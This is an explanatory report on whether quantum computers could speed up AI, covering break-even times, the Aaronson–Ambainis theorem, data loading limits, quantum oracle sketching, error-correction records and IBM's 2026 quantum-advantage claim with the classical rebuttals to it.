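Suppose a quantum computer solves a problem with *M* calls to some function, each taking a time *t*_q, and a classical computer needs *M*² calls, each taking *t*_c. The two finish together when

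*M* × *t*_q = *M*² × *t*_c, which gives *M* = *t*_q/*t*_c.

*Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (Babbush, McClean and colleagues, 2020) shows that, at break-even, the classical computer makes (*t*_q/*t*_c)² calls and both machines run for *t*_q²/*t*_c. If a quantum call takes 10 milliseconds (*t*_q) and a classical call takes 10 picoseconds (*t*_c), then *t*_q/*t*_c is a billion. The machines break even at 10¹⁸ classical calls, which take 10 million seconds, or 116 days. On any smaller problem, the classical computer finishes first.

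Larger speedups break even much sooner:

| Classical calls needed to match *M* quantum calls | Break-even time |
|---|---|
| *M*² (quadratic) | 116 days |
| *M*³ (cubic) | 5 minutes |
| *M*⁴ (quartic) | 10 seconds |
| 2^*M* (exponential) | a third of a second |

Error correction makes the quantum calls slow. Physical qubits are error-prone, so the machine spreads each logical qubit over many of them and checks them constantly. Babbush and colleagues assumed one round of checks takes a microsecond. A Toffoli gate, which flips one qubit if two others are both 1, then takes about 170 microseconds. A function with only 100 Toffoli gates takes 17 milliseconds, while a single processor core could compute it in 33 nanoseconds. Sharing the calls among 3,000 cores cuts the effective time to 11 picoseconds per call, close to the figure used above. The break-even time is then almost a year.

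Useful functions need more than 100 gates. Babbush and colleagues also considered simulated annealing, which searches for a good solution by making random changes and keeping them more selectively over time. For a problem with 512 variables, a quantum step took 440 milliseconds and a classical step 7 nanoseconds. The quantum version would need 320 days to catch up with one classical core, and 880 years to catch up with a classical system a thousand times as fast.

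Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, reached the same conclusion by a different method. They compared a hypothetical future quantum computer, with 10,000 logical qubits and gates that take 10 microseconds, with a single chip like Nvidia's A100. The GPU performs 195 trillion 16-bit operations per second, while the quantum computer would perform about 10,500. For a quantum algorithm with a quadratic speedup to beat the GPU within about two weeks, each function call could contain at most 0.2 of a 16-bit operation, so even one multiplication would be too many. A cubic speedup would allow 45,800 operations per call, and a quartic one 2.8 million.

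Those figures compare the quantum computer with a specialised chip of the A100's size. They imply a break-even time of about two months when each call is a single multiplication, and this time grows in proportion to the size of the call. If a quantum search tried settings for a neural network with 27 billion weights, and each call ran the network on one token, it would break even after about four billion years.

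### What faster gates would change

The break-even time is proportional to the square of the quantum call time, so faster gates shorten it considerably. Newer estimates collected in *The Fast for the Curious* (2025) assume that error correction can deliver a Toffoli gate 5.5 times as fast as Babbush's team assumed. That cuts the break-even time by a factor of 30, from 116 days to about four.

The next table shows how Babbush's two examples change when the classical computer runs a thousand times as fast as one core. The second row applies the newer assumption, and the other rows give the team's own results.

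| Time per Toffoli gate | Function with 100 gates | Simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|
| 170 microseconds | 100 days | 880 years |
| 31 microseconds | 3 days | 29 years |
| 17 microseconds | 1 day | 8.8 years |
| 1.7 microseconds | 15 minutes | 32 days |
| 0.17 microseconds | 9 seconds | 8 hours |

Achieving the figures in the lower rows would require a breakthrough in error correction, and some hardware is slower than others. Babbush and colleagues estimated that each gate would take 17 milliseconds with trapped ions, a hundred times as long as with superconducting circuits, which would make the break-even time 10,000 times longer. They expected their conclusion to hold for energy use as well as running time.

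Studies of particular problems support this. *A gate-time feasibility analysis of quantum breadth-first search for maximum flow problems* (2026) tested more than 30,000 instances of a standard network problem. To match an unoptimised classical program, a quantum computer would need logical gates 30 to 10,000 times faster than one per microsecond, but real gates will probably take microseconds or longer. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) cites similar results for search and code-breaking.

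Some quantum algorithms offer more than a quadratic speedup. *Practical advantage beyond the quadratic speedup limit with fully-quantum walks* (Incudini and Mazzola, 2026) studies a sampling problem in which many two-valued variables all influence one another. Earlier quantum methods gave a quadratic speedup to a classical procedure that proposes random changes and accepts or rejects each one. The new method also uses quantum physics to propose the changes, so it needs fewer proposals. The number of steps falls to roughly its sixth root. If each physical operation takes 20 nanoseconds, the break-even time drops from about 1,000 years to less than a day.

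This result is encouraging because sampling has uses in machine learning, but it is partly an extrapolation. Incudini and Mazzola measured how the work grows on systems with 3 to 10 variables and extended the trend to much larger ones. Their GPU comparison also left out some common ways to speed up the classical calculation, such as running linked copies at different temperatures.

### What the Aaronson–Ambainis theorem rules out

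If quadratic speedups are too small, AI needs something closer to an exponential one. *The Need for Structure in Quantum Speedups* (Aaronson and Ambainis, 2009) conjectured a statement about polynomials that, if true, would mean quantum computers have no exponential advantage in answering yes-or-no questions about random data. In November 2026, a proof settled the conjecture. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (PSI, 2026) reports that an AI research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence found the proof on the third day of a run, using an unreleased Anthropic model. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, verified it.

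The theorem is about how many times a computer has to look at its input, a long string of ones and zeros. An ordinary computer reads one bit per look, while a quantum computer's look can cover many positions in superposition. If a quantum computer looks *T* times and then answers yes or no, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the input bits, with at most 2*T* bits multiplied together in any term.

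PSI gives a small example with four bits:

*f* = 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃.

Flipping *x*₄ always changes the result by 0.5, far more than flipping any other bit does. The theorem guarantees that every such polynomial has an influential bit unless its value hardly varies. A classical computer can therefore read the most influential bit, put its value into the polynomial, and repeat with what remains until the result is nearly constant. That result is roughly the probability that the quantum computer answers yes. This works for almost all inputs, and the number of bits the classical computer must read grows only as a fixed power of *T*.

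On a random input, then, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer looks at the data than a classical computer needs. An exponential saving requires a rare pattern in the data, such as the repetition that Shor's algorithm finds.

Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, rejects a claim on social media that the theorem ends the dream of quantum supremacy. The theorem doesn't affect Shor's algorithm, whose input is highly regular, or simulations of molecules, which mostly don't depend on looking things up in data. It covers only yes-or-no questions, and Yamakawa and Zhandry showed in 2022 that exponential speedups are possible on random inputs when the task is to find a solution. The theorem also doesn't rule out quadratic or quartic speedups.

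Text, images and other training data aren't random, so the theorem doesn't rule out a large speedup for AI. But it does mean that a quantum algorithm must exploit the right kind of pattern to answer yes-or-no questions about data with exponentially fewer looks. Language is full of patterns, and GPUs already exploit many of them. The hard part is finding a pattern that only a quantum computer can use.

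### Getting data in and answers out

Many proposals for quantum machine learning store data in amplitudes. Thirty qubits have about a billion amplitudes, so they can store a list of a billion numbers. In 2009 Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd showed that a quantum computer can solve certain large sets of linear equations exponentially faster than known classical methods when the data is in this form. Machine learning uses linear equations constantly, and hundreds of related algorithms followed.

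But a quantum computer must first load the numbers into the amplitudes. In general, this means going through all of them, which takes as long as many of the classical calculations it is meant to replace. Hoefler and colleagues estimate that their future quantum computer could take in a billion bits per second, a ten-thousandth of what a GPU can. Loading a model with 27 billion 16-bit weights would take about seven minutes. If the computer had to reread the weights for every token, as a GPU does for a single user, each token would take at least that long.

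Many algorithms avoid the problem by assuming a quantum random-access memory, or QRAM, which would look up many stored numbers in superposition. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Vast World of Quantum Advantage*, note that the best known error-corrected designs need an amount of hardware and time that grows in proportion to the number of entries, which can cancel the advantage. Prototypes are tiny. EconoTimes' *Zhejiang University Team Demonstrates Bucket-Brigade QRAM on Superconducting Chip* reports one that looked up entries among four bits with a fidelity of 0.81 and among eight bits with 0.60, where 1 would be perfect.

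Reading the answer is just as restrictive. Alexander Holevo proved that measuring *n* qubits can reliably reveal at most about *n* ordinary bits. Suppose a quantum computer had trained a model and stored its 27 billion weights in the amplitudes of 35 qubits. Each run would yield at most 35 bits, so recovering all the weights at 16 bits each would take at least 12 billion runs. Quantum algorithms therefore suit questions with short answers, such as whether a film review is positive. Hoefler and colleagues conclude that quantum computers will be practical for large calculations on small amounts of data, whereas training a language model requires a large amount of data.

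### When a classical algorithm catches up

Even if loading the data took no time, a quantum algorithm might lose its speedup because someone could find a classical algorithm that comes close to matching it. In 2018 Ewin Tang, then a student, did this for a quantum algorithm for recommending products, which had seemed exponentially faster than any classical method. Researchers call this dequantization.

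A simpler task, which Huang and colleagues use as a puzzle, shows the idea. The task is to multiply two very long lists of numbers, *x* and *y*, entry by entry and add up the products. Each list is scaled so that its squares add up to 1. A quantum computer that can quickly prepare both lists as amplitudes can estimate the sum in a time that hardly depends on their length.

But measuring the amplitudes of *x* simply picks an entry *i* with probability *x*ᵢ². A classical computer with a suitable index to the data can pick entries in the same way. It then looks up *y*ᵢ/*x*ᵢ and averages the results over many picks. The average approaches

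Σ *x*ᵢ² × (*y*ᵢ/*x*ᵢ) = Σ *x*ᵢ*y*ᵢ,

which is the desired sum. About 10,000 picks give an error of around 0.01, whether the lists have a thousand entries or a trillion. The quantum algorithm's advantage came from assuming convenient access to the data, and a classical computer with equally convenient access does nearly as well.

Dequantization doesn't work on everything. Huang and colleagues say that the 2009 algorithm for linear equations keeps its advantage for some problems, but that many of its proposed practical uses turned out to offer only modest speedups.

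### Training landscapes that go flat

Another approach is to build a quantum version of a neural network. Its weights are adjustable settings on a circuit's gates, and an ordinary computer tunes them by measuring how the output changes when each setting shifts slightly. This avoids loading billions of weights, and small versions can run on today's hardware.

Training works by following a slope towards better settings. In 2018 Jarrod McClean and colleagues at Google showed that for many randomly initialised circuits, the slope shrinks exponentially as the number of qubits grows, a problem known as a barren plateau. If every two extra qubits halved the typical slope, a 50-qubit circuit would have a slope of about one part in 30 million. Each measurement is random, so distinguishing that slope from zero would take around 10¹⁵ runs for a single setting. Hardware noise can shrink the slope further.

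Designers can avoid barren plateaus by restricting the circuit or starting from well-chosen settings. But Marco Cerezo and colleagues have argued that a classical computer can simulate many of the circuits known to avoid them, in some cases using initial data collected from a quantum device, because those circuits are simple enough. Restricting a circuit to make it trainable may therefore also remove any advantage of running it on a quantum computer.

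### A proven saving in memory

The best case for quantum machine learning so far is *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, April 2026), by a team that included researchers at Caltech, Google and the startup Oratomic. The team proved that a small quantum computer can do some machine-learning tasks that would require exponentially more memory on any classical machine. Their method doesn't use QRAM, partly because the ordinary processors needed to operate one could often solve the task themselves.

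Their method, quantum oracle sketching, builds up access to the data from a stream of examples. (An oracle is the operation with which a quantum algorithm looks up data in superposition.) Suppose the data assigns a 0 or a 1 to each of 1,000 addresses, and the algorithm needs an operation that flips the sign of the amplitude at every address marked 1. Flipping a sign is the same as turning the amplitude through 180 degrees. The machine does this in small steps:

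1. It receives a random example, consisting of an address and its value.
2. If the value is 1, it turns the amplitude at that address by 0.18 degrees and leaves the others alone.
3. It discards the example and waits for the next one.

After a million examples, each address has come up about 1,000 times, so the amplitudes at addresses marked 1 have turned by about 180 degrees. The count varies by chance, which leaves a typical error of about 6 degrees. Using more examples, with a smaller turn for each, would reduce this error.

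The random rotations at different addresses don't disturb one another, so they don't scramble the quantum state as random operations usually do. The error is proportional to *N*/*M* for *N* addresses and *M* examples. With rotations of a general kind, it would be proportional to *N*²/*M*, and the examples needed for a single look-up would wipe out the advantage. An algorithm that makes *Q* look-ups with a total error of ε needs about *NQ*²/ε examples. Zhao and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this growth rate.

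The algorithm then runs as usual, and a series of measurements turns its final state into a small classical model. Because of Holevo's theorem, the model can't reproduce all of the state's amplitudes, but an ordinary computer can use it to label any number of new examples.

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to three tasks:

- solving sets of linear equations
- classification, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative by drawing a straight boundary between them
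- dimension reduction, which summarises each item with many measurements by a few numbers that capture most of the variation

In each case, the number of qubits needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size, while a classical machine needs memory almost proportional to the size. If the data keeps changing while the underlying rule stays the same, a classical machine with too little memory also needs vastly more examples.

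The proof is based on what a classical machine can remember. Suppose the useful information is scattered so that the machine has to combine something from one block of *N* examples with something from the next. With *S* bits of memory, it can carry at most *S* bits from each block to the next, or about *S* × *M*/*N* bits over *M* examples. If a classical algorithm has to gather *Q*_C bits to solve the problem, then *M* × *S* must be at least about *N* × *Q*_C. Setting *M* to the *NQ*² examples that the quantum machine uses gives

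*S* ≥ *Q*_C/*Q*², up to a constant factor.

For one known problem, *Q* stays constant while *Q*_C is almost as large as *N*, so the classical machine needs almost *N* bits. The argument relies on quantum mechanics being correct, but not on unproven assumptions about how hard a problem is. It is consistent with the Aaronson–Ambainis theorem because the hard cases contain a specially built pattern.

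The team tested the idea on two public datasets: film reviews from the Internet Movie Database and gene activity in individual blood cells, measured by RNA sequencing. The quantum method needed fewer than 60 logical qubits. For the same accuracy, standard algorithms for sparse data (mostly zeros) and quantum algorithms with QRAM needed about a million times as much memory. Classical streaming algorithms, which also read each example once and keep a summary, needed about 10,000 times as much. The comparison counts one logical qubit as one stored number.

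### How much does the memory saving matter for AI?

In these tests, Zhao and colleagues used their mathematical guarantees to predict how accurate the quantum method would be, without running it on a quantum computer or simulating the full circuits. The newsletter *quantum advantage on classical data* calls the work a serious theoretical result, but stresses that it saves memory rather than time and applies to older statistical methods rather than deep learning. It also points out that the classical competitors were general-purpose algorithms. Zhao and colleagues left comparisons with methods tailored to each dataset for later work.

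The tests also involved little memory. If 60 qubits replaced a million times as many stored numbers, the classical algorithms needed at most about 60 million numbers, or 240 megabytes at four bytes each. A phone has many times that, and that much memory costs far less than 60 logical qubits, so the advantage would matter only for much larger problems.

Larger problems take longer because the quantum computer still has to process every example. For a dataset with a million entries and an algorithm that makes 100 look-ups with a total error of 0.1, the formula gives 100 billion examples, ignoring constant factors. Picking out one address among a million takes about 20 Toffoli gates, or 0.6 milliseconds at the newer gate speed, so processing all the examples would take about two years. A laptop could store the whole dataset and finish far sooner.

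The saving also doesn't apply to the memory that limits AI chips. GPUs need that memory mainly for a model's weights and the intermediate results it stores for each conversation. They don't have to hold all the training data, because training processes it in batches. At four bytes per token, even 15 trillion tokens of text would take only 60 terabytes, which fits on a few disks.

According to *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (Markidis, 2026), a real machine would have to keep its quantum state intact during the entire stream, including while it waits for data, and accept new data in the middle of a calculation. Current quantum computers usually receive a complete program and return the results afterwards, so Markidis prepared the rotations on an ordinary computer first and tested this version on matching DNA sequences. It needed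 relatively few examples, but the circuits were still too long for current devices. Preparing the rotations in advance also gives up the guaranteed memory saving.

### The team's replies

Zhao and colleagues anticipated several of these objections. They accept that a classical computer with enough memory for the whole dataset takes a comparable number of steps and may well finish first, because its gates are faster. But they argue that a quantum computer could perform many of the rotations in parallel. If it can process the data as fast as it arrives, the running time depends on the data source and the slower gates no longer matter.

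Another objection is that the proof uses artificial hard cases. The paper's reply is that the quantum algorithm works on any dataset that meets certain conditions, and any classical algorithm that works equally generally must also handle the hard cases. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but a company with one particular dataset doesn't need an algorithm that works on every such dataset, and a classical method designed for its own data might need much less memory.

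The case is stronger where nobody can store the data. In *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, a Quantum Frontiers blog post on the work, the lead author gives the example of the Large Hadron Collider, which produces petabytes of data an hour and keeps perhaps one event in 100,000. A quantum computer could in principle learn from the full stream as it passed. The post also says that 300 logical qubits could outperform a classical machine built from every atom in the observable universe, but only with a dataset and running time on the same scale.

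*Four Ways to Stream* (2026), by other researchers, extends the approach. It builds up rotations in the same way but lets questions arrive partway through the data, so the machine must always have a state ready to answer them.

### Does any known algorithm speed up a large neural network?

A quantum algorithm can do little to shorten the work of running a trained network. Generating a token takes a fixed sequence of steps, with about two operations per weight, so there is no search to speed up. A quantum computer would also have to load billions of weights. Quantum gates, like most optical components, act linearly, so a network that stored its data in amplitudes would need measurements or additional circuitry for nonlinear steps such as softmax. Most of these methods succeed only some of the time.

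Training has more room for improvement because it is a search for good weights. But Hoefler and colleagues list many current machine-learning training methods among the problems with only quadratic speedups, and expect no practical advantage from existing quantum algorithms in the foreseeable future. Quantum Frontiers says that the memory result doesn't yet make quantum computers useful for large language models. Neither source identifies an algorithm that would train or run a large neural network faster than GPUs once the time for error correction, data loading and readout is included.

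The lead author's hope is based on the history of machine learning. Linear classifiers were among the leading methods before researchers had enough computing power to experiment with deep networks, and quantum machine learning may be at a similar stage. Huang and colleagues also prove that classical methods alone can't predict every quantum advantage, so some useful algorithms may emerge only when researchers can experiment on large, reliable machines, which don't exist yet.

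AI might find such an algorithm sooner, as it found the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. But it might also find better classical algorithms, which quantum ones would then have to beat.

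## How close are useful quantum computers, and how might they help AI indirectly?

Even if no quantum algorithm speeds up neural networks, a quantum computer could help AI by simulating materials for better hardware or by producing training data for scientific AI models. Both uses would take billions of reliable operations. The best result as of late 2026 is one logical qubit that has an error about once in 200,000 rounds of error correction. Several companies aim to build far larger machines by about 2029.

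### How error correction works

Helios, built by the company Quantinuum, is among the most accurate quantum computers. Live Science's *'This is easily the most powerful quantum computer on Earth'* reports that its two-qubit operations succeed 99.921% of the time. That is one error in about 1,270 operations, so a calculation that needs a billion operations would be hopeless without error correction.

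An ordinary computer can protect a bit by storing three copies and taking a majority vote. If each copy has a 1% chance of flipping, the vote fails about 0.03% of the time. This doesn't carry over directly to qubits, because quantum physics forbids copying an unknown state and reading a qubit destroys its superposition. A quantum code instead spreads one logical qubit over a group of linked physical qubits. Extra qubits test whether members of the group agree, without revealing what any of them holds. A program called a decoder uses the pattern of disagreements to calculate which errors most likely occurred. It must account for both bit flips, which swap 0 and 1, and phase flips, which change the sign of an amplitude.

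A bigger code can correct more errors at once, but it also has more parts that can fail. Whether it helps depends on how the physical error rate *p* compares with a threshold, *p*_th. The logical error rate is roughly proportional to

(*p*/*p*_th)^((*d*+1)/2),

where *d*, the code's distance, is the smallest number of physical errors that can change the logical qubit without being noticed. Codes with distances of 3, 5 and 7 can correct any one, two or three errors. Each step up this ladder divides the logical error rate by *p*_th/*p*. If the hardware is ten times better than the threshold, each step cuts errors tenfold. If it is twice as bad, each step doubles them.

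### What Helios has achieved

Helios uses 98 barium ions (electrically charged atoms) as qubits and can bring any two of them together. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) stored logical qubits in a colour code, which arranges the physical qubits at the corners of a pattern of tiles and checks each tile. In each run, they prepared a logical state, checked it 20 times and read it out.

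| Distance | Physical qubits, including those for checks | Failed runs | Errors per million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 178 of 15,840 | 550 |
| 5 | 37 | 17 of 21,600 | 38 |
| 7 | 73 | 3 of 29,000 | 5 |

The error rate fell about 12-fold with each step. Much of that drop came from correcting leakage, which occurs when an ion leaves the two states that represent 0 and 1 and then disrupts operations on its neighbours. Laser pulses that return such ions to those states cut the error rate fourfold at distance 3 and eightfold at distance 5.

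The record of five errors per million rests on only three failures, and its 68% confidence interval runs from about three to nine. It also describes memory rather than calculation. In an interview reported in *Quantum error correction ushers quantum into the data center* (Stevens, 2026), Quantinuum's chief executive, Rajeeb Hazra, spoke of "up to a million operations with five errors", but each operation was a round of checks on a stored qubit. When Lavasani's team applied gates to pairs of logical qubits at distance 5, it measured 70 errors per million gates, about a fourteenth of the rate without encoding. Gates at distance 7 would need 146 physical qubits, more than Helios has.

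EconoTimes' *Quantinuum Records Three Failures in 580,000 Quantum Memory Checks* (2026) notes that the test was not a complete fault-tolerant computation, one that keeps working despite faults in its parts. It used only Clifford gates, which an ordinary computer can simulate efficiently. A useful quantum program also needs T gates or Toffoli gates. Most codes can't apply these directly, so the machine must prepare and use up a "magic state" for each one. Lavasani and colleagues list high-quality magic states as the main thing still missing. They also decoded the data after the experiment, although two neural networks on an Nvidia H100 were fast enough to keep up with the machine and nearly as accurate at distance 7.

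A separate Helios experiment used a more compact code and tested the effect of discarding doubtful runs. Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions*, stored two logical qubits in 10 physical qubits and then in 20, not counting those used for checks. The larger version, C₄-Helix, had 46 errors per million per logical qubit per round, down from 210, a 4.5-fold reduction.

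The decoder also assigns a confidence score to each correction. Discarding the least certain 0.4% of runs cut the error rate to 9.3 per million. The published ranges imply that the experiment had about 2,700 runs and five failures, and that the filter removed four of those failures, so the improvement is real but its size is very uncertain. Lavasani and colleagues don't mention any filtering for their record.

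Discarding runs works only for short calculations. The 0.4% corresponds to one rejection per 10,000 rounds of a logical qubit. At that rate, about 37% of runs with 100 logical qubits would survive 100 rounds, but only one in 22,000 would survive 1,000 rounds.

Companies can advertise many logical qubits by using codes that only detect errors. Quantinuum's *Skinny Logic* describes linking 94 such qubits on Helios's 98 ions. The machine must discard a run whenever it detects an error, so these qubits can't do what 94 error-corrected qubits could.

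### IBM's claim and the classical replies

On 30 July 2026, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced that they had demonstrated quantum advantage by running a calculation that leading classical methods could not. They encoded 70 logical qubits and finished the calculation in about 15 minutes. According to The Quantum Insider's *IBM and University of Chicago Demonstrate Verified Logical Quantum Computation* (2026), the circuit had 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates, and encoding cut the effective error rate tenfold.

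The task was to run a random circuit and return strings of ones and zeros with the right probabilities. Although it has no practical use, researchers have used tasks like it since 2019 to compare quantum and classical computers. But if no classical computer can simulate the circuit, none can check the answers either.

Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, explain how the team tried to get round this:

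1. They built a random circuit from Clifford gates alone. Its fidelity, which measures how close the machine's state is to the correct one and is 1 for a perfect match, can be measured efficiently.
2. They added check qubits and kept only the runs in which no check reported an error.
3. They inserted T gates, which make the circuit hard to simulate, but only in places where the checks would not react to them. The fidelity measured for the easy circuit then gives a lower bound for the hard one.

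The first such circuit arranged its 70 qubits in a line. Other researchers soon calculated the exact probability of every string the machine had returned, using about 159 hours of H100 time. This was feasible, though much slower than the quantum computer, and it confirmed IBM's estimate of the fidelity. The IBM team then joined the ends of the line into a ring, which blocks that method, and three of the researchers who did the calculation became co-authors of the revised paper. The new circuit had 64 data qubits, 12 check qubits and 314 T gates. Only one run in about 2,600 passed the checks.

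In November, Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026, *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*) used eight Nvidia H200 GPUs to produce their own samples for this circuit and for an earlier one with 70 qubits and no T gates.

| | IBM's processor | Eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 70 qubits, no T gates: fidelity | 0.37 | exact, apart from rounding |
| Time for 1,726 samples | 1,950 seconds | 1,265 seconds |
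| 64 qubits, 314 T gates: certified fidelity | at least 0.349 | at least 0.908 |
| Time for 1,389 samples | 870 seconds | 864 seconds |

IBM's side had estimated that the 70-qubit task could take a classical computer up to 10²⁵ seconds, many times the age of the universe. The 0.908 figure probably understates the quality of the GPU samples, because Qiu's team checked only 64 of them in detail. With so few checks, the team could not have proved a figure above 0.911 even for a perfect sampler.

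### Why the checkable circuits were easier to simulate

A T gate shifts a qubit's phase, so it can trigger a check in the same way as a phase error. The experimenters could therefore put T gates only where a phase error would go undetected. Good checks leave few such places, especially early in the circuit, because a check made at the end depends on more qubits the further back it is traced. In the 64-qubit circuit, 278 of the 314 T gates were in the last ten of 73 layers, and only one was in the first 50.

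A T gate near the end of the circuit has little time to influence other qubits, so a classical program can handle it with little computation. Qiu and colleagues tested this by moving 36 of the T gates to random positions in the first half of the circuit, ignoring the checks. The largest table of numbers their program would have to store grew about 30,000-fold.

The circuit without T gates had a different weakness. Its qubits were so strongly linked that half of the output bits amounted to fair coin tosses, which a computer can generate without simulating anything. The other half could then be worked out from a table that fits in the memory of two GPUs. The table doubles in size with every two extra qubits, so the method should fail somewhere between 80 and 90 qubits.

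Within a week of the classical result, IBM's team posted another circuit with 35 T gates in its first half. The method of Qiu and colleagues can't simulate this circuit, but it has fewer checks and its certified fidelity is only 0.162. Qiu's team found no general rule that a checkable circuit must be easy to simulate, so a later version may combine many early T gates with a strong certificate. For now, about two GPU-hours of classical computing match the best-certified version of the experiment.

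### What companies promise and what chemistry needs

IBM still aims to have a fault-tolerant computer by 2029, according to Glilot Capital's *IBM Claims New Era of Quantum Advantage* (2026). Thailand Business News' *Quantinuum Breaks Error-Correction World Record by 10x* gives the same year for Quantinuum. The sizes below come from roadmaps the companies published in 2024 and 2025.

| Company | Year | Logical qubits | Operations per calculation |
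|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 2029 | 200 | 100 million |
| Quantinuum | 2029 | hundreds | not stated |
| IonQ | 2030 | 40,000 to 80,000 | not stated |
| IBM | 2033 or later | 2,000 | 1 billion |

IonQ's target is extraordinary next to the others, and no company has yet run a long error-corrected program on even ten logical qubits.

The usual test case for useful chemistry is FeMoco, a cluster of iron, molybdenum and sulphur atoms that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. The task is to find the lowest energy its electrons can have, which chemists can use to work out how it reacts. Kroell, Jacinto and colleagues (2026), in *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits*, estimate that this would take 6,808 physical qubits, 2 billion Toffoli gates and just under a day for a simpler model of FeMoco, and 7,462 qubits, 6.9 billion Toffoli gates and 3.3 days for a more detailed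 one.

IBM's 2029 machine could perform a twentieth of the operations needed for the simpler model, and its 2033 machine about half. The real gap is somewhat wider, since one Toffoli gate usually takes several of the operations that companies count. Better algorithms may close the gap by reducing the number of operations needed. In 2021, Joonho Lee and colleagues estimated that the simpler model would need 5.3 billion Toffoli gates and about 2,100 logical qubits.

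The small number of physical qubits depends on hardware that has yet to be proven at this scale. Kroell and colleagues work for Alice & Bob, a French company that develops cat qubits, which store information in microwaves and almost never suffer bit flips. The code then has to correct only phase flips, which takes far fewer qubits. For the same running time, a standard code on ordinary qubits would need 15 to 39 times as many. The estimate assumes a bit-flip rate of around one in 10¹⁶. At one in 10¹¹, the simpler model would need about 12,000 qubits.

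Helios also needs a much lower error rate. Suppose 2,100 logical qubits must survive 2 billion Toffoli gates, with only one round of checks per gate. That makes about 4 trillion chances to fail, so the error rate has to be about 20 million times lower than the October record. If each step up in code distance kept dividing the error rate by 12, seven more steps would be enough. At the resulting distance of 21, the code would use about 660 physical qubits per logical qubit, compared with 73 in the record.

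Ion machines are also slow. A round on Helios takes several milliseconds, since the neural decoders needed up to half a millisecond per round and were about ten times as fast. Kroell's estimate assumes a microsecond per round. At 3 milliseconds, the same number of rounds would take eight years instead of a day. Quantinuum's *Real Time Error Correction at Increased Scale* argues that a machine with slower gates can still finish first if it needs less correction, and Helios can pair any two qubits, which does allow operations that take fewer rounds. But this would have to cut the number of rounds by a factor of hundreds to bring the time down to a week or two.

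### Better materials for chips and batteries

Electrons in a material influence one another, and an exact description of their joint state at least doubles in size with each extra orbital they could occupy. A quantum computer can represent such a state directly in its qubits. In principle, engineers could use one to find better batteries, memory materials or insulators for chip wiring.

AI could benefit, but only to a limited extent. An insulator that halved the capacitance of a chip's wires would save at most half the chip's switching energy. Better batteries could help a data centre get through grid shortages or start up before its full connection is ready, but they wouldn't reduce the energy a calculation takes.

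Many of these materials can be simulated without a quantum computer. In silicon, copper and most common insulators, each electron behaves roughly as if it moved in the average field of all the others. Density functional theory, the standard classical method, uses this to model thousands of materials a day on ordinary computers. It still makes errors, but other classical methods can correct many of them.

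### Training data for scientific models

Hazra suggests a closer partnership, in which AI would program quantum computers to get the data it needs for "reasoning and prediction". AI models can already estimate the energy of a molecule or crystal in a fraction of a second. They learn from millions of classical calculations and inherit their errors, so more accurate training data could improve the models.

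A quantum computer would produce these examples slowly. At Kroell's speed, one machine could calculate about 370 energies a year for molecules as difficult as the simpler FeMoco model. By comparison, Open Molecules 2025, a public dataset led by Meta, contains over 100 million classical calculations. Smaller molecules would take less time, and a model can learn general patterns from less accurate examples, then use a few thousand accurate ones to correct its mistakes. Producing those few thousand would still take one machine years if every example were as hard as FeMoco.

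Classical computers can also supply accurate training data. In 2025 Microsoft researchers used a large set of high-precision classical results to train Skala, an AI component for density functional theory, and greatly reduced the method's errors for small molecules. Data from quantum computers would be worth paying for only where classical methods can't produce a trustworthy answer. The models that benefit would be specialised ones for chemistry and materials. A language model would gain little from training on a few thousand molecular energies, though it could use the improved scientific tools.

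### Where classical methods still struggle

Classical methods are improving quickly, including on FeMoco. Kroell and colleagues report that another team used them in 2026 to estimate the energy of the more detailed model to about the accuracy chemists need. The calculation would ideally take less than a minute on the Frontier supercomputer. Kroell and colleagues therefore treat FeMoco as a benchmark for comparing quantum designs, no longer as a problem that only a quantum computer can solve. Classical programs have also reproduced a 127-qubit simulation of magnetic spins that IBM once presented as evidence of its machines' usefulness.

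The best reply is that classical methods often disagree about strongly correlated systems, in which no single arrangement of the electrons dominates and the average-field picture fails. Examples include clusters with several iron atoms, some battery electrodes and high-temperature superconductors. Training an AI model on the conflicting results wouldn't show which is right. The fast FeMoco result is an extrapolation without a guaranteed error bound. Without extrapolation, the calculation would take about 23 hours on the Frontier supercomputer, only slightly less than the quantum estimate for the simpler model.

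A quantum computer can keep its error within a chosen limit if it starts from a state reasonably close to the right one. Huang and colleagues describe a proof that a quantum computer can efficiently simulate cooling, in which a material settles into a state whose energy no small change can lower. A classical computer can't do this in general, unless quantum computers have no real advantage on any problem of this broad type. But the proof covers the hardest cases, and the materials that engineers care about may be easier for classical computers. Finding a material's lowest possible energy is probably hard for quantum computers too.

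Early experiments have begun to simulate materials on quantum computers. Particle News' *quantinuums 98ion helios pushes quantum simulation and error correction forward* reports that Quantinuum's Helios computer simulated 36 particles in the Fermi–Hubbard model, which physicists use to study superconductors. The model is a simplified description of electrons that hop across a grid and repel each other. The simulation showed signs of electrons pairing up, but it has not yet been independently benchmarked. In July, IBM (2026) and the software company Qedma said they had resolved behaviour in quantum materials that leading classical simulations missed. IBM (2026) and the company Algorithmiq also reported that a simulation of an irregular material was still competing with the best classical methods after eight months.

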